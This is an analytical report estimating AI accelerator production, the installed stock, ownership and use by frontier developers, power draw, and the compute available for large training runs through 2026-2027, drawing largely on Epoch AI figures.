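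Other evidence makes the lower price plausible. HSBC estimated $30,000 to $35,000 per chip for the GB200 without its rack. Epoch AI calculated that a B200 costs about $6,400 to produce, which at Nvidia's usual profit margin implies a price of $25,000 to $32,000. Epoch reasonably trusts that calculation less than the financial reports, because nobody outside Nvidia knows the margin on a single product, but it supports the lower price, as Huang's count does. If Blackwells are that much cheaper, customers received about 2.2 million Nvidia chips in the quarter to October 2026.

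For Hopper, by contrast, multiplying Nvidia's computing revenue by the chip's estimated share gives $126 billion, well above Huang's figure of $100 billion. He may have rounded heavily, or some of the revenue may have come from other products, such as whole servers and the L40, a less powerful data-centre chip not included in the model.

### AMD's missing breakdown

The same method is less reliable for AMD, which combines accelerators and ordinary server processors in a single revenue figure. AMD disclosed that its Instinct accelerators brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, and that the MI300 line first passed $1 billion in the second quarter of that year. Epoch AI estimates the other quarters by judgement. For the third quarter of 2025, it assumes that accelerators made up between 40% and 53% of AMD's data-centre revenue.

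The split of AMD's chips between models is also uncertain. According to Epoch AI's notes, AMD delivered most of the 44,500 MI300A chips for El Capitan, an American supercomputer, between April and September 2024 and then wound down shipments. But Epoch AI's table shows the MI300A's largest quarter, at 52,000 chips, coming after September. AMD is too small for this to change the world total much, but the quarterly figures for its chips are less reliable than six digits of precision would suggest.

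AMD shipped about 310,000 accelerators in the first nine months of 2024 and about as many in the same months of 2025. Export rules stopped its sales to China in April 2025, and demand for a new model, the MI325X, was weak.

### Google: Broadcom's revenue and the cost of parts

Google doesn't sell its TPUs the way Nvidia sells GPUs, so TPU production can't be estimated from sales revenue. But Google pays Broadcom to turn its designs into finished chips, and Broadcom reports its AI revenue, which was $12.2 billion in its 2024 financial year. Custom accelerators made up 65% to 70% of that. After subtracting about $1 billion paid by Meta, the other main customer, Epoch AI concludes that Google spent $7 billion to $7.5 billion on TPUs.

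To find the price of a TPU, Epoch AI adds up the cost of the processor die, the memory, the packaging and the remaining parts, and then allows for Broadcom's profit:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

A TPU v6e costs about $1,750 to make. If Broadcom keeps 60% of the price as its margin, Google pays about $4,400. At a margin of 50% the price falls to $3,500, and at 65% it rises to $5,000. Google would get 43% more chips for the same money at $3,500 than at $5,000, which is why the brackets for Google in the table are wider than those for Nvidia.

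Analysts disagree most about the price of the TPU v7, which went into large-scale production in 2026. Epoch AI estimates $12,000 per chip, and two outside estimates are $12,000 and $13,000. A semiconductor research firm put it at $8,000, although its estimates for three earlier TPUs were close to Epoch's. At $12,000 each, $8 billion would buy about 670,000 chips, and at $8,000 it would buy a million.

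Broadcom's latest results fit the higher price. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026) reports AI chip revenue of $16.7 billion for its third financial quarter. If custom accelerators again made up 65% to 70% of this revenue, and Google accounted for 78% of that portion, as HSBC had forecast for 2026, Google spent about $9 billion. Dividing this by the 800,000 TPUs that Epoch AI estimates for the third quarter gives about $11,000 per chip. This is only weak support, because Epoch probably based its estimate on much the same revenue.

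The method will also become harder to use. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom began shipping OpenAI's first chip in the same quarter, and Broadcom is adding other customers. As more customers contribute to Broadcom's revenue, estimates of TPU production will depend more on guessing Google's share of it.

### Amazon: an estimate that was 1.8 times too high

Epoch AI first estimated Amazon's production in early January 2026, without a sales figure to start from. It knew most about two large data centres in Indiana and Mississippi that Amazon had built for the AI company Anthropic. Using satellite images and Amazon's statements, it estimated that they held about a million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025. It then had to guess what fraction of all Trainium2s that was.

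Epoch AI first estimated 2.5 million Trainium2 chips in total, and wrote in the notes to its sales table that it was "relatively confident" the number exceeded 2 million. A few weeks later, Amazon put the number at 1.4 million. By Amazon's figure, the two sites held nearly three-quarters of all Trainium2s, if the estimate for those sites was right, whereas Epoch AI's first estimate had implied about 40%. A fuller version of Epoch AI's calculation gives 1.9 million, with a range of 1.3 to 2.7 million that includes Amazon's figure near the bottom.

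The mistake was the guess about how many chips Amazon had elsewhere. Counting the chips in a visible building gives a good minimum for the total but little information about the maximum. Epoch AI now uses Amazon's figure and spreads it over time using analysts' reports, which gives about 300,000 chips for 2024 and 1.1 million for 2025. The correction removed about 740,000 H100e, or roughly 4%, from the world total.

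The number of older Amazon chips is still almost unknown. Epoch AI estimates that between 200,000 and a million Trainium1 and Inferentia chips were delivered in 2024. This uncertainty hardly affects estimates of Amazon's total computing power, because each chip is only about a fifth as powerful as an H100.

### Huawei: analysts who disagree by a factor of four

Huawei publishes no figures for its Ascend chips, so Epoch AI chooses among other people's. For 2024 most analysts agreed on 400,000 to 450,000 of the main model, the 910B, although the *Financial Times* reported 200,000. For 2025 they disagree about both the total and the mix:

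| Source | 910B | 910C | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 550,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 390,000 |
| Bloomberg | not given | about 300,000 | 230,000 for the 910C alone |
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 in total | | at most 150,000 |

The Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China. Until export rules tightened, Huawei relied on processor dies from TSMC and on imported memory, and such a count would exclude any Ascend built from those parts. That could explain some of the differences between the estimates, but Bernstein's and SemiAnalysis's figures for the 910C would still differ by almost a factor of two.

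Epoch AI settles on 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs, close to SemiAnalysis's estimate, mainly because that estimate is far more detailed. The detail is some reason to prefer it, but doesn't show that its total is right. The range in the production table is narrower than the actual disagreement, and Epoch AI warns readers not to take the range too literally. Even using the Commerce Department's figure would lower the estimate of global production in 2025 by less than 3%, but the disagreement is the central uncertainty in estimating how much computing power China can make for itself.

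A smaller Chinese maker, Cambricon, does publish its volumes. It sold 117,436 chips of all kinds in 2025, and Epoch AI subtracts about 7,000 small ones, leaving about 110,000 accelerators. At roughly a quarter of an H100 each, they add less than 30,000 H100e. Bloomberg reports that Cambricon is targeting 500,000 chips for 2026.

### Counting the parts instead

Another approach is to check estimates against factory capacity. An accelerator needs processor dies and high-bandwidth memory, and virtually every high-end accelerator uses TSMC's CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) packaging to join them. If the world's factories couldn't have supplied the parts and packaging for an estimated number of chips, the estimate must be too high.

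TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity. Industry reports collected by Epoch AI put it at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024, 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025 and 90,000 to 110,000 at the end of 2026. With steady growth between those dates, TSMC could process about 320,000 wafers in 2024, 660,000 in 2025 and just over a million in 2026.

The number of accelerators that fit on a packaging wafer depends mostly on their size. A wafer is a disc 300 millimetres across. A Hopper and its memory take up roughly 1,600 square millimetres, and the larger Blackwell package takes up roughly 2,800. With some area lost around the edge, about 30 Hoppers or 15 Blackwells fit on one wafer. These figures are rounded, and the real yield is somewhat lower because some packages fail.

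On these figures, Nvidia needed about 135,000 packaging wafers for its 2024 deliveries and 255,000 for its 2025 deliveries, or 1.9 times as many. TSMC's capacity doubled over the same period. The larger packages would have used up most of the new capacity, which supports the surprising result that Nvidia delivered only 16% more chips in 2025.

The comparison also gives no sign that the estimates are too high overall. Epoch AI assumes that a chip enters packaging about eight weeks before its sale, so the chips delivered in 2025 entered packaging roughly between November 2024 and October 2025. Packaging capacity in those months was about 600,000 wafers. Chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD would together have needed about 510,000, even if every Google, Amazon and AMD chip had been as large as a Blackwell.

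So there was more than enough room for all the estimated chips. The extra half a million Blackwells in Huang's count would need only another 30,000 wafers. Some of the rest may have gone to failed packages, other customers, and chips that Nvidia had made but not yet delivered. At the end of January 2026, Nvidia's inventory was worth $21.4 billion at production cost. Reuters reported that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s, probably intended for China, at the end of 2025. Because the table counts deliveries, the number of chips made in 2025 could easily be several hundred thousand higher.

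Only the supply side of this check is independent. Epoch AI derives the number of components each designer used from its own sales estimates, so those figures can't confirm the estimates. The supply figures also have errors. To count TSMC's processor wafers, Epoch divides the company's revenue by an assumed price per wafer, and its results for the most advanced process in 2025 are 4% to 13% higher than those of SemiAnalysis. The check can rule out the possibility that the industry made 20 million large accelerators in 2025, but it isn't precise enough to distinguish 2.5 million Blackwells from 3 million.

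### What limited production

Packaging and high-bandwidth memory, not processor dies, limited accelerator production in 2025, according to a finding by Venkat Somala listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Rough arithmetic supports the point about dies. About 60 of the largest dies fit on a processor wafer. If three-quarters of them work, one wafer supplies 22 Blackwells, which use two dies each, and the 3.2 million Blackwells delivered to customers in 2025 took about 145,000 wafers. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC produced nearly 2.2 million wafers in Blackwell's process family that year. Blackwell needed about 7% of them, so TSMC could have made many more dies by giving less capacity to other products.

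Packaging had no such reserve, because the packaging line mainly serves accelerators. Memory was also tight, although its market almost doubled, from about $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. At $15 per gigabyte, the middle of Epoch AI's range, $35 billion buys 2.3 billion gigabytes. The Blackwells delivered in 2025 used about 740 million gigabytes, close to a third of that amount.

For 2026, the calculation points to the same two components. The 1.9 million chips that Nvidia delivered between August and October hold about 540 million gigabytes of memory, if each has 288 gigabytes. That is more than 70% of the whole industry's output in the last quarter of 2025, which Epoch AI values at $11.2 billion. Memory makers must therefore have expanded production considerably to supply Nvidia and everyone else.

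The 1.9 million figure is open to some doubt because packaging capacity grew by about 55% between mid-2025 and mid-2026, while Nvidia's deliveries apparently grew by 80%. Nvidia may have obtained a larger share of the capacity, or TSMC may have more capacity than the reports suggest. Nvidia's prices may also have risen in 2026, in which case $43,000 is too low for a GB300 and the chip count is too high. That would counteract the error found in the test on 2025, where the assumed price was too high.

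### How far production could rise in 2027

Packaging capacity is the best starting point for estimating 2027 production, because TSMC must install the equipment before the chips can be made. If TSMC added no capacity after the end of 2026, it could still package about 14% more wafers for chips delivered in 2027 than the annual rate for chips delivered in August to October 2026. If it kept adding capacity for 30,000 wafers a month each year, about as much as in 2025 and 2026, the increase would be 27%. With the same share of capacity and the same package size, Nvidia could deliver 8.6 to 9.6 million chips in 2027, compared with an annual rate of 7.5 million in late 2026.

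Computing power would grow much more, because Rubin would replace Blackwell. If three-quarters of Nvidia's 2027 chips were Rubins, the average chip would be equal to 7.3 H100e, up from 3.4 in late 2026, and the year's output would be 62 to 70 million H100e. Measured by 16-bit performance, where Rubin's advantage is smaller, the same chips would equal only 31 to 35 million H100s. The number of packages could also be lower, because each Rubin Ultra has four dies and will take up more of a wafer.

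Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, has said its AI business might double in the next year, Fierce Network reports. MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) records him describing a commitment to supply 1.3 gigawatts of chips for OpenAI in 2027 and an agreement that gives Anthropic access to 5 gigawatts of TPUs, beginning that year. A TPU v7 is rated at 960 watts, or about twice that including its share of the rest of the data centre. If the gigawatts refer to whole data centres, 1.3 gigawatts would power about 700,000 chips with that rating, and 5 gigawatts would power about 2.6 million. The transcript gives no end date for the Anthropic agreement, so only part of those 2.6 million chips can be counted towards 2027.

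If TPU output doubled from its rate in the third quarter of 2026, it would add about 16 million H100e. With Nvidia and the smaller makers, world production in 2027 would reach roughly 80 to 90 million H100e. Another year of 2.5-fold growth would give about the same total. Reaching that level depends on memory supply. At 288 gigabytes each, Nvidia's chips alone would need 2.5 to 2.8 billion gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, more than the whole industry sold in 2025.

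## How many accelerators exist, how many are running, and who uses them?

By the end of September 2026, chip companies had delivered roughly 29 million AI accelerators, with the combined computing power of about 40 million H100s. Nine months earlier both numbers were close to 20 million. The number running in data centres at any moment is smaller than the number delivered, probably by about a fifth.

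### The stock since 2022

The table gives total deliveries up to the end of each period, in millions.

| End of | Chips | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2023 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 2024 | about 11 | 6.7 | 0.6 |
| 2025 | 20–21 | 20.5 | 1.0 |
| September 2026 | about 29 | about 40 | 1.4 |

The rows up to 2025 are sums of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, with Amazon's own figure used for its Trainium2 chips. Epoch's January 2026 data covered only part of the last quarter of 2025, so the H100e total uses figures for that quarter from Voronoi's *Ranked*, which add up to 4.5 million H100e for the five makers.

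The September 2026 row is a rougher estimate. Deliveries through mid-2025 totaled about 12 million H100e, and total computing power grew by a factor of 2.6 over the next year, which gives about 32 million by mid-2026. Between July and September, Nvidia added nearly 6 million H100e, Google's TPUs added 2 million, and the other makers added somewhat under a million. The Nvidia figure depends on a guess about the price of a Rubin, so the total could easily be wrong by several million. The chip count assumes that makers delivered about 3 million chips a quarter in 2026.

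Earlier estimates were lower. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that Epoch AI announced a total of "over 15 million" on 8 January. By the end of that month, the estimates in Epoch AI's table added up to 18.1 million, with the last quarter of 2025 still incomplete. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the total for the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million. The estimate rose mainly because sales figures for 2025 became more complete, and none of the increase came from chips delivered in 2026.

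Twenty million H100e makes a convenient reference stock. To get the equivalent figure for September 2026, double any result calculated from it.

Computing power is spread unevenly across chips, so the number of chips is a poor measure of it. About 5 million of the 20 million chips delivered by the end of 2025 each had less than a quarter of an H100's computing power. These weaker chips, which include Google's TPU v5e, Amazon's first Trainium and Nvidia's H20, supplied less than 5% of the total computing power. The 3.4 million Blackwells, about a sixth of the chips, supplied more than 40%.

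### How fast it grows

Epoch AI estimated that sales grow 3.3 times a year by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of quarterly sales in H100e. Steady exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and the line's slope gives the growth rate. At the estimated rate, sales double every seven months. The 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1 corresponds to a doubling time of six to eight months.

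That interval comes from the scatter of the quarters around the line. It doesn't cover an error that affects many quarters at once, such as a wrong price for Blackwell, or a change in the growth rate. The growth rate did change, and new capacity has grown by only about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

The data for Amazon, AMD and Huawei start late, which also pushed the fitted rate up somewhat. Epoch AI expects the effect to be minimal because these makers accounted for less than 10% of production at the time. But in its own table, they supplied about 25% of the computing power sold in the first quarter of 2024, or closer to 20% with Amazon's figure corrected.

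If sales grow at a constant rate, the total stock eventually grows at the same rate. The stock roughly tripled in 2025 and grew about 2.5 times in the year to September 2026. At that pace, 60% of all the computing power ever delivered is less than a year old:

share delivered in the past year = 1 − 1 ÷ yearly growth factor

With a stock this young, installation delays matter a great deal and retirements very little, at least for as long as the growth continues.

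### From delivered to running

Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which is often a company that assembles servers. The assembler must then build and ship the server, and the data centre must install it. Epoch AI notes that it does not adjust its figures for the assembler's time, and that installation can take weeks or months more.

CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that hardware started earning money about three months after delivery. By late 2025 it said "within weeks". After adding the assembler's time to either figure, one quarter is a reasonable estimate of the total lag, though it could be two quarters if the owner's building or power supply isn't ready.

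Epoch AI estimates how many chips are running by counting those sold up to an earlier date. If the lag is one quarter, the chips running at the end of 2025 were those sold by the end of September, or about 16 million H100e. If it is two quarters, the total is about 12 million. The difference of 4 million is more than twice what OpenAI was using at the time.

By the same method, between 26 and 32 million H100e were running in September 2026. The fraction of the stock in operation depends on growth as well as on the lag:

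share running = yearly growth factor ^ (−lag in years)

If the stock of accelerators grows 2.5-fold a year, 80% of it is running when the lag between delivery and installation is one quarter, and 63% when the lag is two quarters. If deliveries slowed, the share running would rise even if installation took just as long.

Satellite images and building permits are a more direct way to find running chips, but they cover less than half of the total. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that its database covered 86 sites in September 2026, which held an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. Nobody has publicly catalogued the sites that hold the rest.

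### How long the chips last

Accelerators break fairly often. Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 describes 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, during which 419 unexpected faults interrupted the run. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them, and faults in the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory caused another 72. Those 220 failures equal 1.3% of the number of chips, or about 9% a year at the same pace.

An interruption shows that a chip malfunctioned, and a technician can sometimes fix it with a reset or a repair, so the interruption rate does not imply that a tenth of the stock dies every year. The chips were also fairly new and running at full load, and a rate measured over 54 days may not hold for several years.

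But suppose the worst case, in which each failure is permanent and nobody replaces the chip. With steady exponential growth, the surviving share of everything delivered is

surviving share = g ÷ (g + f)

where *f* is the yearly failure rate and *g* is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. For 2.5-fold growth, *g* is 0.92. With *f* at 0.09, about 91% of the delivered computing power survives, because most of it hasn't had time to fail. The 40 million H100e would shrink to a little over 36 million, a correction no larger than the other uncertainties in the count.

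Owners also retire working chips once newer ones do the job more cheaply. Epoch AI's count ignores these retirements. Epoch acknowledges that exact chip lifetimes are controversial, but thinks many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service. The uncertainty has little effect on the total. If owners had scrapped every chip more than three years old by September 2026, they would have removed about 2.3 million chips, or 8% of the count, but only a million H100e, or less than 3% of the computing power.

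How long a chip stays useful depends on the work. Epoch AI found that leading chips remain in use for frontier training for a median of 3.9 years, with individual designs ranging from 2.3 to 4.5 years. When it counted all notable AI models instead of only the largest, the median fell to about two years. Both medians are for training, and chips can run models for users for longer.

The rental market in 2026 suggests that owners were not rushing to scrap their chips. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% during the year, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre that opened in August 2024 and holds about 300,000 H100e, and part of the newer Colossus 2. A company wouldn't normally pay that much for chips near the end of their useful life.

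Retirements would become important if deliveries stopped. If no new chips arrived and 9% of the remaining stock failed permanently each year, half of the stock would be gone after a little over seven years.

### Who owns them

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

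Google was the largest owner by a wide margin, with about 5 million H100e, or a quarter of the world total. Its own TPUs made up almost 4 million of that, with a 90% interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together owned roughly 7 million, mostly in Nvidia chips.

"Owning" here means controlling. A data centre that Epoch AI assigns to a technology company may legally belong in part to outside investors, or serve as security for a loan. Epoch assigns rented chips to the company that rents them out, so OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear among the owners.

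Many owners hold the remaining 29%. The most important group is probably the neoclouds, newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. CoreWeave is the largest, with 850 megawatts of active data-centre capacity, and Epoch AI says there are at least dozens more. Governments outside the United States have supported other purchases. Nvidia calls these "sovereign AI", and they made up around 15% of its AI sales in 2025. Companies seem to own most of those chips. Scientific institutions such as the American national laboratories own smaller numbers.

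### Who uses them

For AI development, who can use a chip matters more than who bought it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates chip use for research, training and inference in December 2025 by five frontier developers, the companies building the most advanced models. The last two columns compare the median estimates with the operational stock under the two lags.

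| Developer | H100e used (median) | 90% interval | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% | 5% |

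The medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, which is 38% of the operational stock with a one-quarter lag and 51% with a two-quarter lag. Epoch AI's conclusion in May that the five probably used less than half is therefore likely to be right, but it depends on chips being installed fairly quickly. It also leaves out cloud companies' own chips that run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for cloud customers. Including these would add at most 5 percentage points.

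The estimate for OpenAI has the best foundation, because the company has disclosed the power capacity of its data centres, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert power into a number of chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* assumes that OpenAI received the same mix of chips that Nvidia had sold several months before. For example, if Nvidia had sold equal numbers of H100s, which use 1,500 watts each including their servers, and A100s, which use 1,000, then 100 megawatts of new capacity would mean 40,000 H100s using 60 megawatts and 40,000 A100s using 40.

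OpenAI's reported spending is consistent with the estimate of its capacity. The press reported that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. If its capacity grew steadily, it averaged around 900,000 H100e over the year, so OpenAI would have paid about $2 per hour for each H100e, which is a believable price for a large customer.

The evidence on Anthropic's capacity conflicts. An internal OpenAI memo put it at 1.4 gigawatts, nearly three-quarters of OpenAI's. But a competitor's memo isn't an ideal source, and Anthropic's reported cloud bill was only a little over 40% of OpenAI's. If Anthropic had paid the same price per chip as OpenAI, that bill would imply about 700,000 H100e, below the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. Epoch suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, when it would contribute little to the annual bill. This is plausible, since an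 Amazon site in Indiana alone gave Anthropic about 500,000 H100e by December.

The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta's lab are the least certain because the parent companies don't say how they divide their chips. Google says about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business. Some of that half runs Google's own Gemini models for business customers, and some of the other half goes to search and advertising. Outside analysts estimated that in mid-2025 Meta divided its chips about equally between frontier AI and the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Meta then moved strongly towards frontier AI, but nobody outside the company knows how far.

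SpaceXAI's range is narrow for the opposite reason: nearly all its chips were in two data centres in Memphis that researchers had studied closely.

The other half or more of the running chips do many kinds of work. Some run systems that recommend videos and advertisements, which now often use the same type of neural network as language models. Others generate images and audio, run models that anyone can download, or serve smaller AI companies and research in biology and robotics. Epoch AI doesn't attempt a full breakdown.

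Even a frontier developer uses much of its computing capacity for work other than training its next model. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between inference and R&D. In 2024, most of its R&D computing power went to experiments rather than final training runs.

The largest developers hold a growing share of the operational stock. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic both quadruple again in 2026, together they will have nearly 12 million H100e in December, or about 30% of the operational stock, up from 18% a year earlier. Outside forecasts that each will have 5 to 6 gigawatts by then imply about the same total. The two companies can't keep gaining share at this rate for many years, because they would run out of chips to rent from others.

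### How much is in China

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or roughly 1.1 million H100e, counting only official purchases and Huawei's chips. Each of the largest American owners had more, and the Chinese share had fallen over time. Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the Chinese companies' main source of computing power, at least by rated speed, after American rules stopped Nvidia's sales of the H20.

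Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Including the median brings China's total to nearly 1.8 million H100e, or about 9% of the world total. Across the full range, the share could be from 7% to 13%. Epoch AI says its estimate is somewhat higher than those from CNAS and ChinaTalk, though the ranges overlap.

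Epoch AI gets a similar answer with a different method, using customs records and estimates of domestic production. It finds that about 10% of the computing power delivered since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. The American figure is nearly the same as the share owned by the five big American companies, but this is partly a coincidence, because those companies also build abroad and other firms own chips in the United States.

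These figures understate how much computing power Chinese developers can use, because none of them includes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, as American rules generally allow. The largest sites within China are still small by American standards. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest data centre.

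### How much power they draw

The chips delivered by the end of 2025 have a combined rated power of 12 to 13 gigawatts. Cooling, networking and the rest of the servers roughly double that, to about 25 gigawatts. Since some of the chips weren't yet running, about 20 gigawatts is a better estimate of what data centres needed at the time. Epoch AI puts the total at "roughly tens of gigawatts" and compares it to the peak demand of New York State.

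Based on OpenAI's disclosures, its 1.9 gigawatts supported 1.74 million H100e, or about 1.1 kilowatts each. At that ratio, the 32 million H100e running in September 2026, assuming a one-quarter lag, would need roughly 35 gigawatts. All of these power figures are maximums, and actual consumption is lower when chips are idle or lightly loaded.

### Compared with the AI 2027 forecast

In April 2025 a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems overtake human researchers within a few years. Its hardware projections come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025), which expected chips to become 1.35 times as efficient each year and factories to produce 1.65 times as much chip area, for total growth of about 2.25 times a year. The table compares Dean's forecast of the world's stock with the count, in millions of H100e. In the last two rows, the count includes the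 production expected for 2026 and 2027.

| End of | Forecast | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| 2025 | 18 | 20.5 |
| 2026 | 40 | 50–55, projected |
| 2027 | 100 | 130–145, projected |

The stock reached 40 million H100e about three months earlier than Dean forecast, even though it started from a lower level than he assumed. He expected makers to deliver 11 million H100e in 2025, and they delivered nearly 14 million.

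The size of the lead over Dean's forecast depends partly on how computing power is measured. Dean excludes chips weaker than about a quarter of an H100, and doing the same here would lower the 2025 count by about a million H100e. Rubin makes a much larger difference. Dean expected it to perform 6 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, six times as many as an H100. It performs 4 quadrillion, but its 8-bit speed is 8.8 times that of an H100. Measured by 16-bit speed, the projected stock for the end of 2027 is about 100 million H100e, almost exactly what he predicted. The stock is therefore at least keeping up with the forecast, and how far ahead it is depends on the numerical precision developers use.

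Dean underestimated how much electricity accelerators need. He allowed about 750 watts per H100e in 2025, including the data centre, and 15 gigawatts in total. OpenAI's figure is 1.1 kilowatts per H100e, almost 50% higher, even though its fleet is one of the newest in the world.

Dean also predicted that the leading developer's computing power would grow 3.4 times a year, faster than the world's stock, as the biggest companies took a larger share. He estimated that OpenAI had 460,000 H100e at the end of 2024, which at that rate would grow to about 1.6 million by the end of 2025. The later estimate for that date is 1.7 million. He forecast that the leader would use around 10 gigawatts at the end of 2027, and OpenAI's internal forecast for that year is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. Dean treats chip production and distribution as largely independent of the rest of the scenario, so the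 accuracy of his chip forecasts so far is little evidence for the scenario's predictions about what AI systems will be able to do.

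## How large a model could be trained on the chips that already exist?

If all the accelerators sold by the end of 2025 were used to train one model for 90 days, they would perform about 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is about 180 times the training compute of Grok 4, xAI's July 2025 model. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. No company could carry out a run 180 times larger today, because the chips are spread across many sites, most are already in use for other work, and there may not be enough public text to train on. The largest single site could perform about 14 times the training compute of Grok 4.

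### From chips to training compute

The conversion multiplies four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Twenty million H100e have a combined peak of about 4 × 10²² operations per second. At 30% utilisation, they perform 1.2 × 10²² useful operations per second, or 9.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP over 90 days (7.8 million seconds).

The 30% is a compromise between the roughly 20% of the 8-bit peak that Meta's Llama 3 run reached and the 40% that a developer would get by training in 8-bit numbers without losing any efficiency. A training run on the existing chips would total 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP at 20% and 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP at 40%.

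Grok 4 provides a rough check. xAI's Colossus 1 held about 200,000 H100e from February 2025, according to Epoch AI. It would take 49 days to perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 30% utilisation, or 73 days at 20%, and both are plausible lengths for a training run.

A run could also last longer than 90 days. Epoch AI found that frontier language models spend about 1.4 times as long in training each year, and estimates that runs beyond roughly nine months don't make economic sense. Chips and methods keep improving, so a developer with a deadline can gain by starting later with better ones. Suppose they improve at a combined continuous rate *g*, and a run can use only what existed when it began. Then

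value of the run ∝ e^(*g* × start date) × (deadline − start date)

This is highest when the run lasts 1 ÷ *g* years. Epoch's central estimates are yearly gains of threefold from algorithms and 1.35-fold from hardware. That makes *g* equal to ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.4, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

If chips and methods stopped improving, *g* would be zero and this reason to end a run would disappear. A developer could then run the 20 million H100e for a year and reach 3.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP, minus whatever it lost to broken chips.

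Chip deliveries have since doubled the stock. The 40 million H100e delivered by September 2026 could perform about 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 90 days, or 370 times the compute used to train Grok 4. The 26 to 32 million that were probably running could perform 1.2 to 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP in the same period.

### How large the largest runs are

Grok 4 is probably no longer the model trained with the most compute. Developers rarely disclose training compute, but informal estimates for the largest models of 2026, based on the hardware their developers had, come to a little over 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that frontier training compute has grown 5 times a year since 2020. Extending that trend from Grok 4 gives about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026, which is probably too high because Grok 4 was the largest model of its time rather than a typical one. Depending on which estimate is used, a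 90-day run on every chip delivered by September 2026 would be 40 to 140 times larger than the largest run so far.

Some published estimates of training compute rest on thin evidence. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI has estimated a language model's training compute from its benchmark scores. These estimates are reasonable for deciding which models probably exceed some compute threshold, but nobody can use them to test whether more compute makes a better model, because they already assume that it does.

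Training Grok 4 used about 1% of the computation that all the chips delivered by mid-2025 could have done in 90 days. If the largest training run kept growing fivefold each year, it would reach 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP in the autumn of 2028. Sales of computing power grow only half as fast, so each year's largest run would need about twice the previous year's share of the world's chips.

### One site or many

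Training works best inside one data centre, where short, fast links join the chips. In November 2026 the largest was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, which Epoch AI estimates at 1.5 million H100e. It could perform 6.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, and could repeat all of Grok 4's training in under a week.

This limit is rising quickly. The largest site held 100,000 H100e in September 2024, 470,000 in December 2025 and 760,000 in May 2026, and Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months. The largest site's share of all delivered computing power has also grown, from about 1.5% at the end of 2024 to between 3% and 4%. Meta's Hyperion site should reach 3.7 million H100e by January 2028, enough for 1.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 90 days, though it will depend largely on chips that have not been made yet.

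*Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) has a similar calculation for a single month. The usual estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, is roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so 20 such runs would take 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The formula above gives nearly 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the largest data center at the time, which had 370,000 H100e. Lee assumed 16-bit arithmetic, which probably explains most of the difference.

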